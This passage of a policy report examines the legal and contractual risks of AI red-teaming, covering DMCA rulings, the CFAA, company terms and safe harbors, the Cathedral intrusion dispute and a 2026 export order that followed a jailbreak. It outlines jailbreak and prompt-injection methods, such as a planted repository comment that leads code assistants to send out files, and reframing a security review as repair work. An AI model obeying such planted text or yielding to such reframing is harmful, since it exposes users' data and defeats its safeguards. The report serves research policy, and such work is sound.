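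Her reasoning fits the evidence well. Even without Section 1201, the company could have banned the researcher who reported its image generator, and the *Masterkey* team would have faced the same rate limits. Even if the petitioners wanted protection from lawsuits rather than access, they needed an exemption only if getting around a ban or a rate limit violated Section 1201, and the Office concluded that it did not.

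Geiger and Tanvi Chopra describe this conclusion in an article for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. In the Office's view, these techniques alone do not violate the section:

- using prompt injections or jailbreaks to get past a model's safeguards
- creating a new account after a ban or suspension
- bypassing rate limits

Researchers therefore gained something from the ruling even though the Office denied the exemption. A researcher threatened with a Section 1201 lawsuit over a jailbreak can cite the Office's reasoning. The company would find it hard to argue that the entertainment industry needs a broader reading, because a lawyer for DVD encryption had argued for a narrow one. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* similarly argues that the ruling reduced the legal risk but fell short of the protection that supporters had requested.

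An exemption would have been safer for researchers than the Copyright Office's interpretation, which courts may find persuasive but don't have to follow. The interpretation also covers only the techniques. Geiger and Chopra warn that Section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption or digital rights management for AI research unrelated to security. This matters for research on code assistants, because vendors may encrypt or tamper-proof the part that runs on the user's machine.

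### The 2027 cycle

For the next round, the U.S. Copyright Office invited petitions in June 2026 and sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes on October 28, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Supporters have until December 7 to submit their first comments and evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. The Office's overview names only one of the ten classes, on software repair, so it doesn't show whether anyone has renewed the request for AI trustworthiness research.

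The existing security exemption will probably be renewed. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security research policy, reports four petitions to renew it, including one from the computer scientists Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin. The Register plans to recommend readopting every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew substantial opposition. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Researchers who look for security flaws can therefore plan further ahead than those who test for bias.

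### Unauthorized access under the CFAA

The Copyright Office has no authority over the CFAA, which makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. The statute covers practically any computer connected to the internet. Someone who guesses a stranger's password clearly has no authorization. It is harder to say whether the statute applies to people who are allowed to use a computer but use it in a way its owner forbids, as many researchers who test AI models do.

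The Supreme Court considered such a case in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, took money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the CFAA. A person exceeds authorized access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not by misusing information they are allowed to access. If such misuse counted, an employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy could be a criminal.

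The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can lower the gate, or whether a contract or policy can too. If an AI company's terms of service can lower it, a jailbreak that violates them might be a federal crime. If only technical barriers count, the company has to show that the researcher broke through one.

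Before the ruling, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, Jonathon Penney and colleagues examined the problem in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020). At the time, federal appeals courts disagreed about how broadly to read the CFAA, so the same attack could be illegal in one part of the country and legal in another. The paper's examples included model extraction and poisoning. The paper predicted that the Supreme Court would choose a narrow reading and argued that this would improve security in the long run, because researchers could test systems with less fear of legal action.

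The Court chose a narrow reading, but this didn't settle the question for language models. Kendra Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar returned to it in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024) and found that the law on red-teaming was still unclear. Access limits are easy to identify on a computer with folders and passwords, but a chatbot accepts almost any text, and its safeguards are often just a trained tendency to refuse.

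For an ordinary jailbreak, the researcher has the better argument. She has an account and may send text to the model. The company could argue that its safety filter was a closed gate and that she got through it, but the filter limits what the model will write, not which parts of the computer she can reach. Getting the model to write a convincing phishing email, for example, doesn't give her access to stored files. Her position would be much weaker if the jailbreak exposed stored information, such as another customer's conversation.

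In model extraction, similarly, the researcher works out the model's private parameters from answers she was allowed to request, without opening the file that contains them. After *Van Buren*, this is difficult to treat as entering a forbidden area of a computer, though the company might still sue for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets.

The legal risk of prompt injection depends mainly on whose data the attack reaches. An attacker who used CamoLeak, the hidden-comment attack on GitHub Copilot, against a stranger would obtain private files she had no right to open, and it would be little defense that the victim's own assistant fetched them. Legit Security avoided this problem by attacking only its own repository.

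Another part of the CFAA covers intentional damage, which includes impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Poisoning a live product's training data could qualify. Sending so many queries that other customers lose access could also qualify, even though the Copyright Office doesn't regard bypassing a rate limit as circumvention.

### What the Justice Department promised

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use the results mainly to make such systems safer. It does not protect someone who finds a flaw and demands money from the owner to keep quiet. The department also said it would not bring charges merely because someone had violated a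 website's terms of service.

The department based this definition on the copyright exemption for security research, so neither the definition nor the exemption may cover tests for bias and other harmful outputs, even when the tester uses the same methods as a security researcher. Geiger and Chopra reported after the 2024 decision that the department was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws, which is well short of a promise not to prosecute.

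The policy binds only federal prosecutors. States have their own computer crime laws, and companies can sue under the CFAA if they suffer losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The cost of investigating an incident can count toward this sum, so a company that assigns a few engineers to a suspicious account for a week could easily reach it. The company would still have to prove that the access was unauthorized.

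A CFAA violation is easiest to prove after an explicit ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company collected data from Facebook with users' permission. Facebook sent a letter ordering it to stop and blocked its IP address, but the company switched addresses and continued collecting data. A federal appeals court held that the company had violated the CFAA from the time it received the letter. The same court still treated the case as good law in 2022, after *Van Buren*.

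The Copyright Office does not think that the researcher in Geiger's example violates Section 1201 by opening a new account after a suspension. Under the CFAA, however, the decision works against her, because her change of internet address could look a lot like what Power Ventures did, especially if the company had personally told her in writing to stay away.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), by contrast, a judge ruled that researchers would not violate the CFAA by creating fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination, even though the sites' terms forbade it. The researchers sued before starting the work, so the websites had not yet told them to leave. The two cases suggest that a researcher faces more legal risk for ignoring a direct order than for breaking a general rule in the terms.

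### Executive Order 14409

Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcement against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally, or who uses AI during such access to further another crime. It names the CFAA and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud, and specifically includes people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully and then use it for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

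The section contains no exemption for good-faith research. It also doesn't create a new crime, because the president can't amend a statute and the instruction concerns access that is already illegal. The order doesn't mention the 2022 policy, but prosecutors can follow both by declining cases against good-faith security researchers and prioritizing cases against criminals.

The section is also aimed at people who attack computers with AI, whereas adversarial researchers mostly attack the AI itself. Prompt injection can involve both, since someone who plants text that makes a stranger's code assistant steal files has attacked an AI system and also used it to take data. Many researchers now also use AI models to write their attacks. The order changes little for work that is clearly lawful. But a researcher whose test accidentally reaches a stranger's computer has more reason to worry than before,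 because she would have to rely on the 2022 policy in a type of case that the president wants prosecutors to pursue.

### The planted comment under both laws

Under the Copyright Office's interpretation, the academic from the earlier example did not violate Section 1201 by planting a prompt injection in a public repository. If she has to defeat an access control to decompile one of the assistants and find the cause, she will probably need the security exemption. She has a good claim to it because she is using her own machine to study a security flaw. The exemption would not override a software license that bans reverse engineering.

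Her tests also look safe under the CFAA. She owns the machine and the files, and she uses valid accounts to reach the models. The tests may violate a company's terms, but after *Van Buren* that is a weak basis for a criminal case, and under the 2022 policy federal prosecutors are not supposed to bring one.

The comment is the bigger problem because the repository is public. A stranger could download it, ask a code assistant for a summary and unknowingly send real files to the academic's address. She would then have other people's data, and she would struggle to claim that she hadn't expected this, because she wrote the instruction to cause it. A prosecutor might still accept that she acted in good faith, but the 2022 policy protects only research designed to avoid harm.

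She can largely avoid this risk by making the repository private. If the test has to run on a public one, she could write the instruction to request only an unusually named folder on her test machine. She could still see whether her assistant obeys planted text, and a stranger's assistant would find nothing to send.

### Lawsuits and charges so far

There appears to be no public record of a lawsuit or criminal charge under the CFAA or the DMCA for good-faith AI red-teaming. The closest cases involve different conduct. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of people under both statutes, alleging that they used stolen customer keys to reach its AI service and get around its safeguards, then sold this access to others who used it to make harmful images. The stolen keys make this a much easier case than one about a jailbreak through the tester's own account.

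In February 2024, while defending itself against a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times*, OpenAI told a court that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It based the accusation on the newspaper's use of many prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles. OpenAI did not bring a hacking claim of its own, but a researcher without a newspaper's legal budget might still reasonably hesitate to run a similar test.

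## Terms of service, account bans and company safe harbors

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts its terms of service, which can forbid research that no statute forbids. The company can enforce those terms by closing the account, and it doesn't need a court's permission. The academic who planted a comment in a repository therefore has to consider her contracts with three companies as well as anti-hacking law.

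### What researchers agree not to do

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover ChatGPT and its other services for individuals. Users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which closely describes jailbreaking. They also may not get around rate limits, decompile the software or try to discover the "underlying components" of the models. The last rule probably covers model extraction, even when the researcher sends only ordinary questions.

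Individual users also may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Read literally, this rules out a script that sends a thousand test prompts to ChatGPT and saves the replies. Researchers can avoid this restriction by using the API, the interface through which programs reach a model, which is covered by a separate business agreement. The June 2025 version of that agreement allowed customers to extract data in the ways the service permits, but it still banned reverse engineering and bypassing safety mitigations, so jailbreaks remained prohibited through the API.

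Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) similarly ban decompiling, automated access without an API key or other permission, and bypassing protective measures. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific and applies to all its customers, including Claude Code users. They may not bypass guardrails "by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs (e.g., jailbreaking or prompt injection)" without Anthropic's prior authorization.

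The academic's comment is a prompt injection, so this clause seems to cover her test of Claude Code even though she attacked only her own dummy files. The policy's exception for security research on systems that the researcher owns or operates applies only to the part on breaking into computers and networks. That exception would let her use Claude to look for flaws in her own software, but it doesn't clearly let her make Claude itself misbehave.

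A more unusual Anthropic clause forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". A researcher testing whether insults or threats make a model less likely to refuse requests might have to send thousands of them. The word "needless" probably protects a planned experiment, but Anthropic decides whether the abuse was needed.

### What happens after a breach

Anthropic can warn, slow down, suspend or ban a user on suspicion of a violation. OpenAI can suspend someone for breaking its terms, or if it determines that their use could cause risk or harm to anyone. Both companies accept appeals. Anthropic also tells users that an output blocked by a safeguard doesn't by itself mean they have broken its policy. This should reassure researchers whose prompts are repeatedly blocked by a safety classifier, though they can't tell from it how many blocks will draw attention.

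Anthropic forbids people to get around a ban by using a different account, so a banned researcher who does this breaches her contract. When the US Copyright Office refused the exemption for AI research, it concluded that opening a new account after a suspension does not by itself violate copyright law's rule against circumvention.

A company can also bring a claim for breach of contract, and the terms favor the companies. Users of Anthropic's consumer services agree to cover losses and reasonable legal fees arising from their breach. OpenAI requires something similar only from businesses and organizations, and only for third-party claims. Both companies limit their own liability to a user to the greater of $100 or the user's recent payments, as far as the law allows, so a doctoral student who loses half a year's work to a mistaken ban would have little to gain from suing.

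### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbors

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They checked whether each company ran a research access program, offered any legal safe harbor, explained its enforcement decisions and allowed appeals. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for how they enforced their rules. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

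"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. It withholds most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. It does describe the case of an artist who complained about copyrighted images, which supporters of the copyright exemption also cited. Midjourney gave him no refunds when it suspended his accounts, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. Its bans also covered credit cards and email addresses.

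Several companies already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into another user's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Researchers most need protection when a company dislikes their findings, but under these terms the company could then deny it by deciding that they had acted in bad faith.

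The proposed legal safe harbor would have companies promise not to sue researchers who follow a published disclosure policy. Under the template wording, the company treats their work as authorized under the CFAA, gives up claims under the DMCA, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. If someone else sues, the company says that the researcher acted in good faith. In return, the researcher tests only the systems the policy covers, leaves other people's data alone, and keeps a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A company can't waive criminal law, so anyone whose tests might produce illegal images would still need the government to grant them legal protection.

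A company that promises not to sue a researcher can still close the researcher's account, so Longpre and colleagues proposed a technical safe harbor. Under it, companies would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would restore any they had closed by mistake. They would also agree not to restrict research merely because it might hurt their interests.

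A criminal can claim to be a researcher to seek safe harbor protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that legal protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterward, so someone who sold stolen data would not be protected by calling it research. This test works less well for account bans, because a company may have to decide within hours whether to stop an account that looks like an attacker's.

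Researchers have proposed two ways to protect legitimate research from account bans. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, give them access through the institution's own API keys, and answer for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Alternatively, companies could suspend accounts first and then offer a transparent, independent appeal. Advance approval would suit planned studies better, but independent researchers might struggle to get it. Anyone could appeal, but only after a suspension had stopped their work.

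The proposal had at least one immediate effect. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise now

OpenAI kept that extension in its bug bounty rules as of November 2025. It pays nothing for jailbreaks, explaining that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". But it promises safe harbor for research on such problems that follows the rules, and the rules override any conflicting agreement. A researcher who complies therefore has a good answer if OpenAI objects that she bypassed its safety mitigations.

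Under OpenAI's separate safety bounty, researchers can earn rewards for reporting ways to evade its account suspensions and bans.

Anthropic's public promises not to sue are narrower and probably don't cover jailbreaks. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models, and its bounty excludes jailbreaks. A researcher who finds a jailbreak without permission and reports it by email is giving the company evidence that she broke the usage policy. Anthropic may not want to punish such researchers, since it asks for their reports, and it could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that protects them.

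Researchers can apply for permission through a separate scheme, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. It takes applications from people who want to look for jailbreaks of Constitutional Classifiers, the safety classifiers that guard some of Anthropic's models. It does not cover other kinds of research, such as studying whether Claude gives worse advice to people with foreign names.

| | Longpre and colleagues' proposal | OpenAI's bounty rules | Anthropic's bounty rules |
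|---|---|---|---|
| Version | March 2024 | November 2025 copy | May 2026 |
| Does the promise not to sue cover jailbreak research? | Yes | Yes, if it follows the rules | Doubtful, because jailbreaks are out of scope |
| Does the company promise to spare accounts? | Yes, with reasonable efforts | Not among its listed commitments | No |
| When can the researcher publish? | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | When OpenAI authorizes it, with a 90-day target | When Anthropic confirms in writing |

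The biggest remaining gap is the technical safe harbor, which would protect good-faith researchers from account bans. The companies have mainly offered protection from lawsuits, which were always rarer than bans. Anthropic also reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher acted in good faith, as it did in 2024, although it says it will generally presume good faith in anyone who follows its guidelines.

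### Shared reports and a shared safe harbor

In March 2025, Longpre and a larger group of specialists in security, machine learning, law and policy proposed a fuller system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, so that companies could reproduce them and judge their urgency without a long exchange of emails. Companies would run disclosure programs based on bug bounties but open to a much wider range of flaws, and would adopt model legal wording to protect participants. A coordination center would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

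The center would spare the academic from filing three separate reports. It would also have to share reports carefully, because a report sent to every developer of a vulnerable system is useful to an attacker who obtains it before all those developers have acted.

In January 2026, HackerOne introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that any organization can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). An adopting company treats good-faith AI research as authorized, agrees not to take legal action over it, exempts it from terms of service that would forbid it, and supports the researcher if a third party brings a claim. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the framework builds on the Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers. Unlike that policy, the framework extends to AI safety and to unintended behavior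 in general, so it could protect someone who tests a hiring tool for bias.

Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* describes HackerOne's AI safe harbor as an extension of its Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a 2022 text for ordinary software. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, its guidance on the older text, advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. If a researcher and a company disagree about good faith, it advises them to look to common practice in security research. This gives the researcher a basis for arguing her case, which she lacks when the company whose system she tested is the only judge.

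The new safe harbor covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, but a code assistant often connects to other companies' systems. The CurXecute attack on Cursor, for example, arrived in a Slack message, and a safe harbor promise from Cursor would not have bound Slack. OpenAI's safety bounty similarly requires anyone who tests tools connected through the Model Context Protocol to also obey the terms of the companies that run them.

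Adopting the AI safe harbor is voluntary, and it isn't clear that any leading AI developer has done so. In May 2026, the AI safe harbor field was blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty rules. The field for the older safe harbor was also blank, even though Anthropic's rules promise not to sue, so the blank fields are weak evidence that Anthropic hasn't adopted either one.

AEF-1, a standard from a group of independent evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, covers organizations that evaluate models by arrangement with developers. It sets minimum conditions for their independence, their access to the model and the openness of their results. An evaluator with too little access may miss a dangerous ability, or report one that the finished product doesn't have. The European Union's code of practice also calls for developers to give outside evaluators appropriate access, but it doesn't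 make clear what that means in practice. AEF-1 should help evaluators negotiate with companies, but it offers little to academics who test the same product that customers use and have no agreement to negotiate.

### The Cathedral dispute

Even a researcher who joins an official program can end up in a dispute with the company over whether it authorized her work. Anthropic and Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, had such a dispute in October 2026. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days to break into Anthropic's systems and failed, but its AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours.

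The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, exposing contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. Cathedral did not reach source code or model weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

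Anthropic and Cathedral agree that outside researchers may test Anthropic's systems through its bounty program, and UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* calls the testing authorized. But Inc. Russia, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the program's rules by failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and of exaggerating the consequences for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

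The published rules partly address this. Anthropic tells researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, to keep none of the data and to report any data they see by accident. Retrieving one harmless record might have been enough to prove the flaw existed. Cathedral could answer that the flaw's seriousness depended on how much could be reached through it, and that Anthropic needed to know. Both arguments are reasonable, and choosing between them would require the agents' logs.

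Logs matter more when researchers use agents. A person who opens a folder of salaries can see at once that they should stop, but an agent working overnight will stop there only if its operators planned for it. The operators also can't give a complete report unless they recorded every step. If Cathedral's report was incomplete, incomplete logs could be an innocent explanation, although nothing in the press accounts establishes that this is what happened.

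The route through other companies' software raises a harder problem. In its 2025 disclosure policy, Anthropic excludes systems that a third party owns, operates or controls, and tells researchers to follow that party's own process. The 2026 bounty rules are less clear, because they allow a $100 reward when Anthropic coordinates a fix by a third party, which a researcher could take as a sign that Anthropic wants to hear about such flaws. But Anthropic can't authorize anyone to attack a supplier's servers, and its promise not to sue doesn't bind the supplier. The press accounts don't report that Anthropic relied on the third-party exclusion in its complaint against Cathedral.

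Cathedral told the affected software makers about the flaws and did not name the companies publicly. Anthropic disconnected the services and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. There was no sign that anyone else had exploited them. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the *Post*. He considered them serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

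The research improved security at Anthropic and its suppliers, whether or not Cathedral followed the rules. An attacker would have taken the same route through the suppliers, and a program that excludes that route will miss some of the most useful findings. Anthropic still has good reason to insist on a full account, because a company can't tell its customers what an intruder saw, even a well-meaning one, until it knows everything the intruder accessed.

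Cathedral could also afford a dispute with Anthropic more easily than most researchers could. Investors value it at $1.4 billion, and three federal agencies had recently hired it for security work. A graduate student accused of the same thing would need a lawyer and would probably lose her account before finding one.

### Why companies want limits

The App Association objected to the copyright exemption on the grounds that a company can't tell an unknown tester from a criminal. The same objection applies to account bans. Someone who sends hundreds of requests for help with malware might be trying to get malware or measuring how often the model refuses.

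Bounty programs already have a partial solution. Anthropic requires participants to register their test accounts with a HackerOne email address and to attach their HackerOne name to every request. A company could use such labels to route flagged accounts to a human reviewer before suspending them. Criminals could register too, so the label shouldn't give anyone immunity. But a review would be a small burden compared with losing a useful researcher, and the label gives the company someone to contact.

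User privacy justifies stricter limits. The academic's dummy files belong to her, but the records Cathedral exposed described customers and partners who had not consented. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid testers to use other people's data, and Longpre and colleagues included the same condition in their proposal. This part of the dispute is mostly settled. The remaining arguments concern research on a user's own account, where the only likely harm is to the company's reputation and safeguards.

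Reading reports is also a burden for companies. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that the company kept the program invitation-only so it could give participants timely feedback. GitHub keeps its bounty rules strict partly because of the number of weak reports. Jailbreak reports take especially long to check because they are hard to reproduce. This burden is a good reason to limit rewards and leave some emails unanswered, but a weak reason to ban accounts, since a company can leave a report unread without punishing the person who sent it.

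Researchers object that invitation-only programs let companies choose their critics. Longpre and colleagues reported that some applicants never heard back, and that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees improved their chances of getting access. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticized a system in which companies write their own tests and grade themselves. Outside testing can't solve that problem if the company also selects the testers and can remove them.

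### How much research do the rules prevent?

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service support the claim that this threat exists, since they explicitly forbid common research methods and reserve the right to close accounts. There is also decent evidence that companies have carried out the threat. Longpre and colleagues knew directly of account suspensions by four companies, although outsiders can check only the Midjourney case.

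How much research this has prevented is far less certain. The best account comes from the 2024 discussions among Longpre and colleagues and their peers. Some researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting, and some chose milder attacks than they would have liked, such as testing text when images would have been more revealing. The sample leaves out people who gave up or never began, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, so it could easily understate any chilling effect. It could also overstate the effect, because researchers who had trouble with a company had more reason to join the discussions.

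Longpre and colleagues also observed that most red-teaming focused on Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download, and on OpenAI's models. Fear of bans could explain Llama 2's popularity, since nobody can suspend a researcher who runs a model on her own computer, but a downloaded model is also cheaper to query and doesn't change from week to week. OpenAI's models were popular even though the company's terms forbade jailbreaks, partly because it often enforced those terms loosely.

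The volume of published work is evidence against a severe effect. By early 2024, researchers had released dozens of studies of jailbreaks and related attacks, many on commercial models, and many findings about code assistants have followed. However, much of the later work comes from security companies, which have lawyers and gain customers from publicity. It is weak evidence about the effect on students, journalists and artists, or on research into bias and other harms for which no bounty exists.

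Companies could narrow this uncertainty with their records of how many suspended users appealed on the grounds that they were doing research, and how many of those users got their accounts back. A survey could supply the rest if it asked both people who finished a project and people who dropped one whether they had feared a lawsuit, a prosecution or a ban. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether a wider promise not to sue would lead to much new research, or whether most of the missing research depends on researchers being able to keep their accounts.

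## The June 2026 US export order after a jailbreak report

In June 2026, a jailbreak report led the US government to restrict the jailbroken model, and the company shut it off for every customer for more than two weeks. Researchers who report jailbreaks usually have to worry about their own accounts.

Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on Tuesday, June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on Thursday.

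Late on Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Axios' June 12 *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic faced financial and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

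Commerce allowed selected organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable became available again the next day.

### What the bypass produced

Few outsiders have read Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, reviewed it at Anthropic's request. Willison quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for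 testing the repairs.

Programmers need this kind of help every day, but an attacker could use it too, because a model that repairs a flaw also reveals where the flaw is. Moussouris concludes that no company could block the behavior without making its model worse at defense.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable identified a number of vulnerabilities and, more worryingly, wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested whether less capable models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, were among those that found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested reproduced the exploit, including those three, GPT-5.4 and four other Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7). Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest, so an attacker would have gained little by getting this exploit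 from Fable.

Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this result, and its post doesn't include the code or the number of attempts. But Moussouris also thought that other models had almost all of Fable's abilities, which supports the result.

The comparison is weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked. Amazon used known flaws, and Fable might have found harder ones in unexamined code. Anthropic responds that the technique was narrow. Before the launch, its own staff, outside companies and the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Nobody had reported one by June 30 either. These results make it less likely that Amazon's technique could have unlocked something much worse, but they don't rule it out.

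### How using a model became an export

Export controls usually apply to things that leave the country, such as machine tools or blueprints, but they also cover "deemed exports", which can happen entirely inside the United States. If a turbine maker in Ohio shows a controlled blade design to a Brazilian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export of the design to Brazil. The rule doesn't apply when the person receiving the information is a US citizen or permanent resident.

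Lutnick's order treated access to Fable in a similar way, so it covered a German student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign staff in San Francisco as well as a bank in Frankfurt. Americans could legally have kept using the model if Anthropic had been able to distinguish them from other users.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells one company that it needs a license for a certain kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This letter covered every foreign national in the world, which was unprecedented. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and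 did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

The legal basis was doubtful. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the provisions that Commerce cited. One concerns military-intelligence use by people from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It is hard to see how that provision could cover civilian users in other countries, such as France.

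A deeper problem is that a deemed export requires someone to "release" technology to a foreigner. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Fable's users exchange text with the model and never see its source code or weights. The export rules don't treat sharing the machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to something like the source code. By the same reasoning, Commerce probably couldn't establish a release by arguing that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities from its answers.

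This argument is weaker for Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. Commerce's legal case was therefore strongest against some of the people who build and test the models, and poor against ordinary users in the United States.

The export attorney Dilyn Loveless sets out the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export law has always covered intangible technology and software. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious choice was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. That is a good reason to act quickly, but it doesn't give Commerce authority over model use if use isn't an export. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the case may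 never settle whether Commerce has that authority.

### The government's reasons and the disputed talks

Lutnick did not explain the specific danger in his letter, and Anthropic said officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally. Commerce relied on powers over technology that could reach a foreign military or spy agency, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). Republican and Democratic members of the House asked Lutnick what analysis preceded the order and whether other companies should expect the same treatment.

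Officials gave reporters further reasons. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. That would help explain why the order covered Mythos, which Anthropic never released to the public. The Decoder, citing Axios, reports that at least five companies besides Amazon complained to senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

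Kessler later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had called. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original safeguards and the ones in place after the dispute, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. It is unclear whether they had reached that view of the original safeguards by June 12, but if they had, the order is much harder to justify.

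The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. In *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic had at first dismissed the report and refused to do anything. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. These accounts may describe the same conversations, since the company could have been willing to work on its safeguards but not to withdraw the model.

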